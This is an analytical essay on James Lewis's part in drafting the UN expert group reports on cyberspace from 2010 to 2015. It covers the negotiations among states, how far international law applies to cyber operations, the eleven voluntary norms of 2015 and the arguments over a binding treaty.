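# James Lewis and the UN expert group reports on cyberspace, 2010 to 2015

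## The UN expert groups and Lewis's part in them

Between 2009 and 2015, three small groups of government experts met in private at the United Nations and wrote the reports on which most international discussion of state conduct in cyberspace is now based. Each was a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which reports to the UN General Assembly only if all its members agree. In their reports of 2010, 2013 and 2015, the experts affirmed that international law applies to states' use of computers and networks, and they set out voluntary norms, which are non-binding expectations of how a responsible state behaves. They also recommended confidence-building measures, such as exchanging contacts or military doctrine, to make states less likely to misread one another. Governments call the result the framework for responsible state behaviour in cyberspace. James Andrew Lewis, a former American diplomat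 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, worked on the drafting with all three groups.

Lewis came to the subject from arms and export control. He served in the State and Commerce Departments and negotiated on transfers of conventional arms and technology. According to *James A. Lewis*, a profile from the Institute for Corean-American Studies (ICAS), he led the US delegation to the experts group of the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which some forty states coordinate export controls on arms and on civilian goods with military uses. According to Vail Symposium's *James Andrew Lewis*, a speaker's biography, he also worked on encryption policy and on the espionage risks of high-technology trade with China. At CSIS he directed the technology programme and became a senior vice president. The author's note to his 2017 CSIS essay, *Sustaining Progress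 in International Negotiations on Cybersecurity*, now lists him as a non-resident senior adviser. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) lists him as a distinguished fellow for technology policy.

### Russia's proposal and the first group

The UN took up the subject because Russia kept raising it. In 1998 Russia introduced a draft resolution in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and international security. In 2000 it proposed principles as the basis for a legal instrument or code of conduct that would outlaw "information weapons". Camino Kavanagh's *The United Nations, Cyberspace and International Peace and Security* (2017), a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), traces the initiative to Russian worry about Western dominance of the computer industry and the military advantage that information technology had given the United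 States in the 1991 Gulf War. Lewis says Russia was already proposing a treaty in 1998, but Kavanagh dates the idea of a legal instrument to 2000.

Western governments distrusted the plan. The Russian text dealt with information itself, so it covered the content of messages as well as the security of networks. It also gave governments the central role in managing the risks and did not mention the companies and technical bodies that ran most of the infrastructure. No state with an advanced military wanted to discuss its capabilities in public. Michele Markoff, the State Department official who served as the American expert in five of these groups, recalls the politics in a collection by Salvi, Tiirmaa-Klaar and Lewis (2026), *A Handbook for the Practice of Cyber Diplomacy*. She says Russia was too weak in the 1990s to make Washington negotiate bilaterally, so it used the UN to force the United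 States to engage. Russia renewed its resolution every year, softening the wording to win votes. After several attempts to move the topic to other committees failed, Russia proposed a GGE as a way to proceed.

The General Assembly regularly uses such groups to study new security problems. It asks the Secretary-General for a study, and the Secretary-General appoints experts from a limited number of states, taking geographical balance into account. They meet in New York and Geneva for a total of a few weeks over about a year. Their report may not exceed 7,000 words, including the covering letters and the list of names. The experts are formally independent advisers, but Lewis wrote in his essay for CSIS that in the cyber groups they represent their countries, and that the GGE became a "proxy for negotiation between states". He found it an unsatisfactory one because states outside the group had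 no chance to see their opinions in the text.

Governments were slow to staff the groups with diplomats. Of the fifteen states in the 2009–10 group, only seven sent someone from the foreign ministry. The others sent soldiers, officials from technical agencies and, in Estonia's case, an associate professor at an IT college. Lewis thinks this put the Western side at a disadvantage. In his chapter of the handbook, he recalls that Russia sent a veteran of the 1980s strategic arms talks to the negotiations for the 2013 report, who at one point got Western technical experts to disagree with their own countries' positions.

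The groups work by consensus, so any member can veto a report. The first group, made up of fifteen states, met in 2004 and 2005 and ended without a report because its members' views were too far apart. The public record contains little else about it, since a group that fails leaves no agreed text.

### The three groups that agreed

The next three groups all reached consensus. The figures below come from the chairs' letters submitting the groups' reports, each titled *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (United Nations, 2010, 2013, 2015).

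| Report | Chair | States | Sessions | Representing UNIDIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Andrey Krutskikh, Russia | 15 | Four, November 2009 to July 2010 | James Lewis, Kerstin Vignard |
| 2013 | Deborah Stokes, Australia | 15 | Three, August 2012 to June 2013 | James Lewis, Kerstin Vignard, Ben Baseley-Walker |
| 2015 | Carlos Perez, Brazil | 20 | Four, July 2014 to June 2015 | James Lewis, Kerstin Vignard |

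The five permanent members of the Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) sat in every group. The group grew to twenty members in 2014 because other states increasingly wanted to take part.

### Consultant or rapporteur

The last column of the table gives the official record of what Lewis did. In each letter, the chair thanked UNIDIR, the group's "consultant", and named its representatives. Baseley-Walker attended the first session of the 2012–13 group and Vignard the second and third, but none of the letters lists particular sessions for Lewis. None of the chairs called him a rapporteur. In UN committees, a rapporteur is usually an officer the delegates elect from among themselves, and Lewis was not a member of any delegation.

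Lewis and CSIS use the title "rapporteur" in the looser sense of someone who helps a chair to draft. The title appears in the author note to his 2011 article, *Confidence-building and international agreement in cybersecurity*, and in a 2014 biography from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which adds the 2013 group. Other biographies use different titles. The World Economic Forum's *James Lewis* calls him "advisor" to the three groups, and *James A. Lewis*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, calls him "senior advisor" to four, without identifying the fourth. *James Lewis*, from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) in Washington, makes the largest claim, that he "drafted the GGE norms".

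Lewis's own chapter does not support a strong claim about his part in the reports. He writes that the chairs developed the texts from older agreements and member states' suggestions, and he does not mention himself. Only the biographical note at the end, which gives him a CSIS chair that the centre no longer lists, describes his work on norms and confidence-building measures as "foundational". Markoff never names him. She praises, without naming them, the "experienced scribes" who edited the diplomats' prose in the last expert group, in 2019–21, and had worked on earlier ones. The drafters therefore evidently mattered. Karsten Geier, a German diplomat who wrote the handbook's chapter on the UN negotiations, credits the 2010 breakthrough partly to the experts' diplomatic skill.

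In the 2015 letter, Perez thanked UNIDIR, and he also thanked five of the experts, from France, Kenya, Pakistan, Spain and the United Kingdom, for facilitating the discussions on the draft report. At least in that group, then, several people shared the work of reaching agreement on the text. Lewis was present at all three negotiations and could have shaped the wording, but these accounts don't show which sentences, if any, came from him.

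### Drafting the 2010 report

Lewis's description of the 2009–10 negotiation is nonetheless the most detailed account of how such a text is written. At first, the working text contained rival language from the United States, China, France and others, in the square brackets the UN uses to mark wording that is not agreed. The experts had no common idea of norms, and Lewis remembers nothing in the brackets on confidence building or capacity building, the UN's term for helping states that lack the skills, institutions or technology to secure their networks.

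Krutskikh then agreed to stop trying to merge the submissions. He instead began every morning session by presenting a "chairman's draft", which he wrote to reflect his sense of the previous day's discussion. Members proposed changes on the floor or in writing, and he adopted those that the wider group could accept. The procedure gave him control of the discussion. It also meant that the experts were now amending a single text instead of each defending a national paper.

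Much of the content came from elsewhere. The idea of norms drew on the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary arrangement whose members agree to restrain transfers of missile-related technology, and the confidence-building measures drew on Cold War arms control. For the reports from 2010 to 2015, Lewis lists the Treaty on Conventional Forces in Europe and the Helsinki agreement among the sources of the chairs' language. He notes that these were bargains among great powers, not UN texts. Reusing their wording saved effort, since states find it harder to refuse a phrase they have already approved. The approach of seeking norms instead of a treaty was older than the group. In his 2011 article, Lewis dated the first such proposals to 2008.

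Lewis also advises negotiators to take intractable subjects off the table, or to cover them with a reference to language that the UN has already adopted. The successful groups set aside internet governance and, in the words of his 2017 essay, "papered over the difficulties" on human rights by invoking the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They did this only in the later reports, since the 2010 text does not mention human rights.

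When the experts could not leave a disputed issue out of the report, they could word it ambiguously. Some members of the 2009–10 group thought existing law was inadequate for conflict in cyberspace, while others thought it was sufficient and feared that new rules would restrict speech. In paragraph 16 of the report, the group included a sentence for each side, one saying that existing agreements already include relevant norms and the other that additional norms "could be developed over time".

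Markoff gives a different account, in which the decisive document was a 16-page American paper proposing that states affirm that international law applies to cyber operations and adopt confidence-building measures. To the Americans' surprise, Krutskikh adopted the paper as his own. Nobody objected much until the final week, when China, which had been silent, rejected both proposals and sent a new diplomat to limit the damage. Russia defended the report, and China managed only to cut twelve pages of explanation on international law, leaving a four-page report.

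Lewis's and Markoff's accounts of the confidence-building measures could both be true. If Krutskikh based his draft on the American paper, Lewis could rightly remember the chair introducing the measures, and Markoff could rightly credit Washington with them. Krutskikh's letter does mention background papers from individual members. Their accounts of the law are harder to reconcile. Lewis writes that legal issues "did not figure greatly" in the early discussions, which is an odd description of a draft that was three-quarters legal explanation.

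Both accounts are by Americans looking back over many years, and both contain errors that show up when checked against documents. Markoff says China was represented by Fang Binxing, known as the father of the country's internet firewall, and that he played computer games during meetings. The official list of experts for China names two foreign ministry officials, Li Song and then Kang Yong, but not Fang, though he may have come as an adviser. Lewis places the eleven norms of 2015 in the 2013 report.

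### South Africa's condition

Capacity building entered the draft in the last few days, and only after South Africa's delegate said he would withhold consent unless the report covered it. South Africa was the only African state in the group, and he spoke "on behalf of the developing world". Lewis does not name him, but the list of experts has only one South African for the closing session, Major General Mario Brazzoli of the Department of Defence. Krutskikh added the proposal. The idea was not new to the United States, which had for years answered Russia's calls for a weapons ban by urging every country to build up its own defences.

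Later reports expanded the clause on capacity building. In 2013 the experts gave the subject its own section and asked states to consider how to provide technical and other assistance, particularly to developing countries. In 2015 they acknowledged that some countries might be unable to carry out the new norms until they had adequate capacity, so the rest of the framework depended in practice on assistance.

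States have found it much harder to agree on who should pay. Geier, in the volume by Salvi and colleagues, sees the extent of any duty to transfer technology as the central issue. Private companies own much of the technology that poorer states want. These companies would benefit from a safer network, but not from giving away products that were expensive to develop. Some states want a UN agency for the purpose, perhaps modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, while others prefer bilateral aid and existing coordinating bodies. By 2024 UN discussions had moved towards an online portal and a voluntary fund, but the details were still undecided.

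### Five recommendations and the value of a short text

The United Nations report of 2010 ends with five recommendations, which come to 94 words by Lewis's count:

1. further dialogue among states on norms for their use of information and communications technologies (ICTs), to reduce shared risk and protect critical infrastructure;
2. measures to build confidence and reduce risk, including exchanges of national views on the use of ICTs in conflict;
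3. exchanges of information on national laws, security strategies, technologies, policies and best practices;
4. the identification of ways to support capacity building in less developed countries;
5. a search for common terms and definitions.

These items are an agenda for more talks. None obliges a state to do or refrain from anything, and the fifth shows that the experts had not agreed on what their terms meant. Still, this was the first consensus a UN expert group had reached on the subject, and the later groups worked through most of the list.

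This group succeeded where the first, in 2004–05, had failed, although Krutskikh chaired both and eleven of the fifteen states were the same. Lewis partly credits the report's brevity. It is only about 1,200 words long, while the first group had "reportedly" produced long and detailed drafts, and in 2011 he recommended the short form to future groups. He also thought the report was short because the experts agreed on little except that the threat was growing. By Markoff's account, it was short because China had cut it, which would make its brevity a concession to reach consensus rather than a drafting strategy.

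Politics had also changed since the first group's failure. Kavanagh, in the UNIDIR study, notes that the second group coincided with a new US administration's attempt to "reset" relations with Russia, and that the disruption of Estonian networks in 2007 had by then drawn the world's attention. Geier likewise stresses how much more visible and disruptive the technology had become. These changes probably contributed more to the 2010 agreement than the report's brevity did. A short text may well have helped the second group after its predecessor's failure, but later groups reached agreement without one. In 2015, a year after Russia annexed Crimea, experts from twenty states agreed on a 17-page document, compared with 11 pages in 2010.

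## The 2013 finding that international law applies to cyberspace

In June 2013, experts from fifteen states, including China, Russia and the United States, agreed that international law applies to what states do with computers and networks. They wrote in paragraph 19 of their report to the United Nations that international law, and in particular the UN Charter, "is applicable and is essential to maintaining peace and stability". The 2010 group had only acknowledged that existing agreements include relevant norms.

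The experts added some detail in the neighbouring paragraphs. Sovereignty, and the norms and principles that flow from it, apply to states' online activities and to their jurisdiction over infrastructure on their territory (paragraph 20). Efforts to secure networks must go "hand-in-hand" with respect for human rights (21), and states should cooperate more closely against criminals and terrorists (22). States must meet their obligations regarding internationally wrongful acts attributable to them, and must not use proxies to commit such acts (23). An act is internationally wrongful if a state is legally responsible for it and it breaches one of that state's international obligations.

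The experts chose weaker wording for private hackers, writing only that states "should seek to ensure" that non-state actors do not use their territory unlawfully. Lewis had suggested in 2011 that the most important norm to agree on might be one making states responsible for their private citizens' actions. Governments still dispute whether any such duty is legally binding. In *International law*, a chapter of a UNIDIR volume on the UN talks of 2021–25, Gronke and Steinbrecher (2026) record that France and Japan treated it as an obligation, while the United Kingdom wanted to discuss it among the voluntary norms.

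Michele Markoff, the American expert, calls the 2013 group's work a breakthrough. For more than a decade, governments at the UN had argued over whether cyberspace needed new rules. If the existing rules applied, a government could accuse another of breaking obligations that both had already accepted. An expert report creates no obligations, though the General Assembly welcomed this one later in 2013. But the UN Charter already binds every member, and after paragraph 19 China and Russia could no longer easily argue that it does not apply in cyberspace.

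### China's resistance and the sovereignty paragraph

China resisted this finding longest. In her chapter of the handbook by Salvi and colleagues, Markoff recalls that Chinese officials had argued in 2010 that information technology was "unique" and needed "new" rules. In 2012–13, China's expert was mostly silent but occasionally protested against the legal discussions. She concludes that China did not want constraints, even those of the law of armed conflict. Russia wanted a binding treaty, but it submitted its own detailed paper on international law and accepted the final text.

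By early in the last week, fourteen of the fifteen experts had agreed to the report, but China still rejected the sentence on international law. According to Markoff, a meeting in California between Presidents Xi and Obama broke the deadlock. Someone casually told the Chinese negotiator that newspapers would probably run a front-page story critical of Xi if only one permanent member of the Security Council rejected international law in cyberspace. The negotiator gave way. Markoff took part in the negotiation and tells the story as an American success. Her timing is also slightly off, since she has the talks ending the day after Xi's visit began. The visit began on 7 June, and according to the chair's letter, the talks ended that same day.

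Markoff accepts one argument that China's expert made. The expert pointed out that no incident known at the time had crossed the threshold of the use of force or amounted to armed conflict, and asked why the group should affirm the law on those subjects and what rules applied every day in peacetime. American officials considered these questions at home and responded by proposing peacetime norms to the next group.

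The sovereignty paragraph probably made the sentence on law easier to accept, although Markoff does not describe an explicit bargain. China and Russia hold that a nation's "information space" is sovereign territory, where domestic law limits what people may say. In paragraph 20 they obtained an affirmation of sovereignty right after the affirmation of law. Markoff reads paragraph 20 as covering physical equipment and not content. The experts mentioned only infrastructure when they wrote about jurisdiction, but they also applied sovereignty to states' conduct of "ICT-related activities" in general, and they did not mention content. The human rights paragraph comes next and limits what a sovereign may do at home, so each government could quote the paragraph it preferred.

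### Force, self-defence and the law of war

The experts agreed in 2013 that international law applies to cyberspace, but not on how it applies, and they wrote in paragraph 16 that common understandings on this required further study. The General Assembly then asked the 2014–15 group to study the question, which the group addressed in a separate section of the 2015 report, paragraphs 24 to 29. Three disputes in that section concern the most dangerous situations.

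One disagreement is over what counts as force. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against each other, but the Charter does not define the word. Lewis, in the volume by Salvi and colleagues, puts the threshold at actions that cause casualties or destruction. Markoff writes that the American definition probably requires some lethal effect. Stuxnet, the computer virus that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant in 2009–10 and killed nobody, was a use of force by Lewis's definition and probably not by the one Markoff describes. Her statement that no cyber incident between states has yet crossed the threshold therefore depends on the definition used. Lewis observes that the leading cyber powers stay below the threshold to avoid escalation, while they continue to coerce and damage one another.

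In paragraph 26 of their report to the United Nations, the 2015 experts listed the Charter commitments they considered of central importance: sovereign equality, the peaceful settlement of disputes, restraint from the threat or use of force, respect for human rights, and non-intervention in other states' internal affairs. They didn't say which cyber operations would breach these commitments.

Article 51 of the Charter preserves the "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", but the Charter does not define "armed attack" either. The International Court of Justice held in 1986 that only the gravest uses of force qualify, so a state could suffer unlawful force and still have no right to respond with force in self-defence. Estonia faced a version of this question in 2007, when a cyberattack hit its government networks. By Markoff's account, it came close to asking its NATO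 allies to discuss invoking their collective defence clause.

The 2015 group dealt with self-defence in paragraph 28(c) by noting "the inherent right of States to take measures consistent with international law". The words "inherent right" come from Article 51, but the paragraph leaves out "self-defence". The experts opened the sentence with the hope that states would use ICTs peacefully, and recalled that the Charter applies "in its entirety", which includes Article 51. They added that the matter needed further study. Supporters of a right to self-defence could find it in the sentence, while opponents could say that the group had never mentioned it.

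The group treated the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, similarly. In paragraph 28(d) it noted "established international legal principles", including, "where applicable", humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction. All four are basic to the law of armed conflict, but the experts did not name that law. Distinction requires attackers to separate military targets from civilians and civilian objects. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. Necessity limits force to what a legitimate military aim requires, and humanity rules out needless suffering.

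Applying them to software is difficult in any case. An attacker who releases a program like NotPetya, Russian malware that hit tens of thousands of targets in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe in 2017, may not control whom it harms. Lewis had noted in 2011 that it was also unclear how much a commander must find out about a target network before attacking it.

The 2015 group was more specific about attribution, which means determining who carried out an operation and which state is responsible. It warned that evidence that an operation came from a state's territory or infrastructure may not be enough to attribute it to that state, and that accusations "should be substantiated". This wording protects states from hasty blame, but a guilty state can also cite it in its own defense.

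Markoff's claim that China would not allow even a repetition of the 2013 language in 2015 is nearly right. The experts repeated the sentence in paragraph 24, but only as something the 2013 report had "stated". In paragraph 28, however, they said directly that existing obligations under international law "are applicable to State use of ICTs", which is hard to reconcile with her view that international law made no progress.

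### Lewis's case for leaving it vague

Lewis had recommended this kind of restraint in his 2011 article, before the 2013 group met. He wrote that a new group might usefully review the ambiguities in the law of armed conflict but would be "ill-advised to seek to resolve them", because agreement was unlikely at the time. He also rejected simply extending that law to cyberspace, because it was unclear how much damage would count as force and there were few precedents. The 2013 group affirmed the law and left its application for later, though this does not show that it was following his advice.

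In his 2026 chapter for Salvi and colleagues, he turns the advice into a general defence of "constructive ambiguity", by which he means phrases that all parties can accept and interpret later. His main precedent is the UN Charter, whose drafters, by his account, deliberately left "force" and "armed attack" undefined to reach agreement and to preserve governments' discretion. A group of experts with a few weeks of meetings was unlikely to define these terms for software when the UN's founders could not define them for tanks and aircraft.

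This position rests on Lewis's view that law is secondary to power and self-interest in states' decisions. He argues that small states favour legal argument because it offers some protection from stronger neighbours. He recalls an author of the *Tallinn Manual*, a study by legal scholars of how international law governs cyber operations, remarking that lawyers could solve the cybersecurity problem in a week if diplomats got out of the way. Lewis calls this hubris, noting that the articles on state responsibility by the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, are still a draft after more than twenty years.

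The example is weaker than he suggests, because legal drafting can influence governments' arguments long before they sign a treaty. The Commission completed the articles in 2001, and states have never made them into a treaty. But Gronke and Steinbrecher note that the articles largely reflect customary law, which binds states without a treaty. Australia, Singapore, Thailand and the European Union all relied on that law in the recent UN talks when they discussed who is responsible for a cyber operation.

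### The collapse of 2016–17

Lawyers want more precision. *Digital Clarity* (Molina-Clemente and Zarmsky, 2025), for example, calls for clearer application of international law in the digital space. One objection to Lewis is that an ambiguous sentence only postpones a dispute, which is dangerous if governments discover their disagreement during a crisis. Lewis's own 2011 article supports this objection. He warned there that unresolved legal ambiguities increase the chance that states will misread cyber operations and escalate. His advice concerned the timing of common understandings on the laws of war, which he thought would "ultimately" be necessary.

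The next group met in 2016 and 2017 and ended without a report. According to the UN record cited by Gronke and Steinbrecher, one reason was disagreement over aspects of how international law applies. Markoff writes that the group broke down over an attempt to affirm Article 51, on the right of self-defence, which China would not accept. In their compromise, the 2015 experts had mentioned this right without naming it.

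That supports the lawyers' claim that the dispute had only been postponed. But it is poor evidence that greater precision would have worked, because the group failed when some members asked for precision. Markoff also calls Article 51 a "pretext" and blames the bad relations that followed Russia's annexation of Crimea. The damage was limited, since the 2015 report remained the starting point for later talks. If the experts had insisted on the word "self-defence" in 2015, they might well have lost that report too. The better argument against Lewis is that ambiguity helps only if states use the extra time to narrow their differences, and they have done very little of that on the hardest questions.

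### From 2021 to 2026

The clearest change concerned the law of armed conflict. In 2021 a new group of 25 experts, again including China and Russia, noted for the first time that international humanitarian law applies only in armed conflict. They recalled the four principles from 2015 and asked for further study of how and when these apply. Earlier reports had not named this law, and the word "only" reassured governments that feared it would spread into peacetime. In the same year the Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG), a UN negotiating body open to all member states, reaffirmed that international law applies, which made a finding by fifteen experts a position of the whole UN membership. According to Markoff, China was willing to leave the earlier reports alone as long as nobody tried to extend the common understanding of the law.

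A second OEWG worked from 2021 to 2025 and made little further progress on the three disputes, as Gronke and Steinbrecher show:

| Question | Wanted clearer language or a broader reading | Objected or urged caution | Result by 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When is a cyber operation a use of force? | Brazil, Finland, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom | Israel, Russia | No agreed threshold |
| When does it permit self-defence? | Austria and South Africa, after an armed attack; New Zealand, Singapore and Thailand, also when one is imminent | Cuba, Russia, Syria | No consensus |
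| How does the law of armed conflict apply? | Thirteen states in a joint paper, including Brazil, Germany and Senegal | China, Cuba, Nicaragua, Russia | The final report records only that states expressed views |

The objectors argued that recognising the law of armed conflict in cyberspace would legitimise military operations there. Supporters replied that this law is meant to protect civilians once fighting has begun and does not authorise anyone to start it. The supporters have the stronger argument, since the same law has long governed conventional weapons without making war lawful. The phrase "how and when" left China and Russia enough room to join the 2021 consensus and then resist similar language.

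The OEWG partly answered China's old question about peacetime. States agreed that an operation below the threshold of force may still violate other principles, such as sovereignty or non-intervention. But they could not agree on whether sovereignty is itself a rule that a state can break, as Brazil, France, Japan and others maintain, so it is unclear whether an intrusion into a foreign government's network is unlawful or merely unfriendly.

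The Global Mechanism, the permanent UN forum that succeeded the OEWG, took up international law on 22 July 2026, during its first substantive session. Russia and Iran had wanted a thematic group on law, while Canada, France and the United States preferred to treat it across all topics. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary of the session, lists two thematic groups, neither of them specifically about law. One covers emerging threats, and the other covers basic capacities for protecting infrastructure and implementing the framework.

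Governments now do most of the detailed legal work in papers they publish on their own interpretation of the law. When the second OEWG began in December 2021, 23 states had issued one. Twelve more did so during the talks, and Belgium and Slovenia followed afterwards. *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (Khotcholava, 2026) gives the same total of 37 for October 2026, which is less than a fifth of the UN's membership. The 37 include all five permanent members of the Security Council.

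The European Union has claimed a much larger total of more than a hundred states by including the joint positions of the African Union, which has 55 members, and of its own 27. Both totals are correct, but a regional text has to suit many governments and cannot show how each would judge a particular operation. Even a national paper may leave its legal status unclear. Scottish Legal News' *States urged to clarify legal weight of cyber positions* describes a study's recommendation that governments make this status clearer, because their statements can help to interpret treaties.

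## The voluntary norms of 2015

China's expert had asked in 2012–13 what rules applied to states every day in peacetime. The next group answered with eleven norms in paragraph 13 of its 2015 report to the United Nations. In paragraph 10, the experts wrote that norms are voluntary, reflect what the international community expects of a responsible state, and help other governments judge a state's conduct and intentions. They are not meant to forbid anything that international law otherwise allows.

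A state that breaks a rule of international law owes the victim reparation, and the victim may take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps meant to make the offender stop. Ignoring a voluntary norm can bring criticism, but it gives rise to a legal claim only if the same act also breaks international law.

### The eleven norms

The experts lettered the norms from (a) to (k) without sorting them. Five mainly call for restraint. States should:

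- (b) weigh all the relevant information after an incident, including the wider context, the difficulty of attribution and the extent of the harm;
- (c) not knowingly let anyone use their territory for internationally wrongful acts involving ICTs;
- (e) respect human rights, including privacy and freedom of expression, when they secure their networks;
- (f) not conduct or knowingly support cyber operations that violate their obligations under international law and intentionally damage critical infrastructure or impair the services it provides to the public;
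- (k) not harm another state's computer emergency response teams, the specialists who deal with serious incidents, and not use their own teams for attacks.

The other six concern cooperation and protection. States should:

- (a) work together on measures that make ICTs more secure and prevent harmful practices;
- (d) consider how best to exchange information, help one another and prosecute terrorists and criminals who use ICTs;
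- (g) protect their own critical infrastructure;
- (h) respond to appropriate requests for help from a state whose critical infrastructure is under attack, and to requests to curb such attacks from their own territory;
- (i) take reasonable steps to keep the supply chain for ICT products trustworthy, and try to stop the spread of malicious tools and hidden functions;
- (j) encourage people to report software vulnerabilities responsibly, and share the remedies.

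Lewis's chapter in the volume by Salvi and colleagues attributes this list to the 2013 report, but he had dated it correctly in CSIS's *Cyber Stability, Conflict Prevention, and Capacity Building*, adapted from his 2020 remarks to the UN Security Council. The confusion is understandable because, as Kastelic (2026) explains in *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour*, the 2013 group discussed law and norms under a single heading, and the next group separated them. The "foundational norms" that Lewis credited to 2013 in his 2017 essay for CSIS are the 2013 group's findings on sovereignty, the UN Charter and human rights.

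In December 2015 the General Assembly welcomed the new report without a vote, in resolution 70/237, and called on all member states to be guided by it. This gave norms written by twenty experts the political backing of the whole membership, and any government could now cite them to another. The Assembly did not make the norms binding, so Lewis overstated their status in 2020 when he said that norms define "the international obligations that states have accepted". Cuba and Iran have since complained that too few states took part in writing the list. The Assembly has repeated its call in later resolutions, which weakens the complaint, although accepting a finished text is not the same as helping to write it.

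### An attack on a power grid

If a criminal group in state B shuts down the power grid in state A, and B's government knows about the group but leaves it alone, four of the norms are directly relevant.

A's government must first decide whom to blame. Under norm (b), it should consider the technical evidence, the political context and the scale of the damage before it accuses B, because attackers elsewhere may have routed their traffic through B. The norm sets no standard of proof. Russia has demanded one, telling other states that "undisputable technical facts" must support an accusation.

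Norm (c) seems to cover B's toleration of the group, but B could argue that it does not apply. The norm's wording covers only internationally wrongful acts, for which a state must be responsible, and a private gang's crime may not be any state's act. Many governments read the norm more broadly. Kastelic records that Denmark, India and Portugal invoked it against malicious non-state actors in the UN talks of 2021–25, and that France and Switzerland did so against ransomware, software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays.

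Under norm (h), state A can ask state B to stop the attack and ask other states for help restoring the grid. B should respond to an "appropriate" request, with due regard for sovereignty, but the experts did not say who decides what is appropriate or how quickly B should answer.

Norm (f) looks like the most important of the four because a power grid is clearly critical infrastructure, but the norm applies to B only if B carried out the attack or knowingly supported it. Giving the gang money or targets would count as support, but knowing about the attack and doing nothing may not.

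The norm also covers only activity that violates a state's obligations under international law. In a war, B's own army might lawfully disable a power station that supplies an enemy headquarters, if the expected harm to civilians was not excessive. Lewis therefore said in 2020 that the norm "is not a ban on cyberattacks", and that states may still carry them out if they observe humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction. Those principles apply in armed conflict. In peacetime, whether the attack was lawful would depend on the disputed rules about force, intervention and sovereignty, so the norm is unclear wherever those rules are. The experts left the condition about international law out of the summary at the front of their report, which may be why people often take the norm for a flat prohibition.

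### Lewis's case against a treaty

In his 2011 article, Lewis explained why he preferred norms to a treaty. His first reason was the difficulty of defining cyber weapons in order to ban them. An attacker needs only a laptop, an internet connection and a few programs, most of which are commercial products or easy to derive from such products. Lewis concluded that cyberattack is "a behaviour rather than a technology".

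He also thought that nobody could verify compliance, since the tools are small, portable and easy to hide. In his handbook chapter he writes that cybersecurity has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has a binding treaty behind it and can rely on a global network of sensors and on the surveillance systems of a few states.

Even if a treaty could solve these problems, states would not want to give up cyberattacks, which are cheap and give them a military advantage. A UNIDIR survey that Lewis cited in 2011 found that 33 of the 133 states it reviewed included cyberwarfare in their military planning and organisation. Espionage makes states even less likely to give up cyberattacks, because breaking into a network to spy takes much the same techniques as attacking it. A pledge not to attack first could therefore amount to a pledge not to spy, and it might even cause a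 crisis if a victim mistook spying for an attack. In 2017 Lewis added that states have seldom banned a form of military activity entirely, and have usually done so because the weapons could cause disproportionate suffering and mass effects. Cyberattacks have not aroused the same revulsion as those weapons.

Lewis's last premise was that non-binding commitments can work. Governments had restrained missile technology exports under such an arrangement, and he expected widely accepted cyber norms to prepare the way for formal agreements. In his 2017 account, a state is more likely to observe a norm if the norm serves its interests, given the chance that others will observe it too, if the state cares about its reputation, and if the norm fits its values. He thought adherence ultimately rested on power, or the threat of it.

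The points about definition and verification count mainly against a treaty that bans weapons. States could instead prohibit certain conduct, for instance by making norm (f) binding, without having to define a weapon. To check compliance they would have to work out who was behind an attack, but a voluntary norm requires that too. Lewis also thought in 2011 that people often overstated the difficulty. The missile precedent fits software only loosely, because customs officers can stop a rocket motor at a border but, by Lewis's own argument, nobody can stop software that way.

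The claim that states will not give up a useful tool is much stronger, and it is probably enough to explain the lack of a treaty. But it is also a reason to doubt that states will observe voluntary norms when an attack would serve their interests.

### Russia's case for binding rules

Russia and its partners argue that voluntary norms cannot keep the peace, and Russia told the OEWG that such norms benefit only states with more developed ICT capabilities. Its reasoning is presumably that a strong state can trace and punish an attack by itself, while a weak one needs rules that others have to obey. During the 2023 and 2024 sessions, Russia proposed a draft UN convention on "international information security", with Belarus, Cuba, Nicaragua, North Korea, Syria and Venezuela as co-sponsors. Iran and Pakistan also favoured a binding instrument.

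The same camp had proposed a code of conduct in 2011, when members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a Eurasian security grouping that includes China and Russia, put forward a draft. According to Lewis, its sponsors combined police cooperation with their own worries about access to information. They believed that stability required sovereign control over each country's "information space" and a promise not to threaten or use force in cyberspace. China, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan later submitted a revised version, which the 2015 experts only "noted" before recommending their own list. The code was also voluntary, so the two camps disagreed about more than legal form. Western states did not want to endorse sovereign control of information, which a government could use to justify censorship.

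Pavlova and Painter (2025), in *The UN's Permanent Process on Cybersecurity Faces an Uphill Battle*, reply that states which routinely break political commitments also break treaties, and that a new negotiation would let authoritarian governments keep only the commitments they like. Painter, a former chief cyber diplomat at the State Department, has long defended the existing norms, but Russia's invasion of Ukraine, in breach of the UN Charter, is good evidence for their first point. That point alone, though, would count against almost any treaty, and states sign treaties partly because a breach gives the victim legal remedies. A better objection is that existing law already provides remedies for the worst cyberattacks. A treaty would have to add something to that law, and governments do not agree on what.

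Russia is unlikely to get its convention in a forum that works by consensus. According to Pavlova and Painter, most developing and middle-ground states are unwilling to start treaty talks, partly because they do not want to follow several negotiations at once. Russia could still seek a vote in the General Assembly, as it did to start the negotiations on the UN cybercrime convention.

### Observance and consequences

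By 2020 Lewis conceded that adherence to the norms had been "mixed". His examples of progress were the creation of the OEWG, confidence-building work by regional organisations, and more money and attention for capacity building. These are all diplomatic activities, and none shows that any state held back from an attack. He acknowledged that the secrecy of cyber operations makes changes in behaviour hard to measure, and that some governments believed others had not observed the norms.

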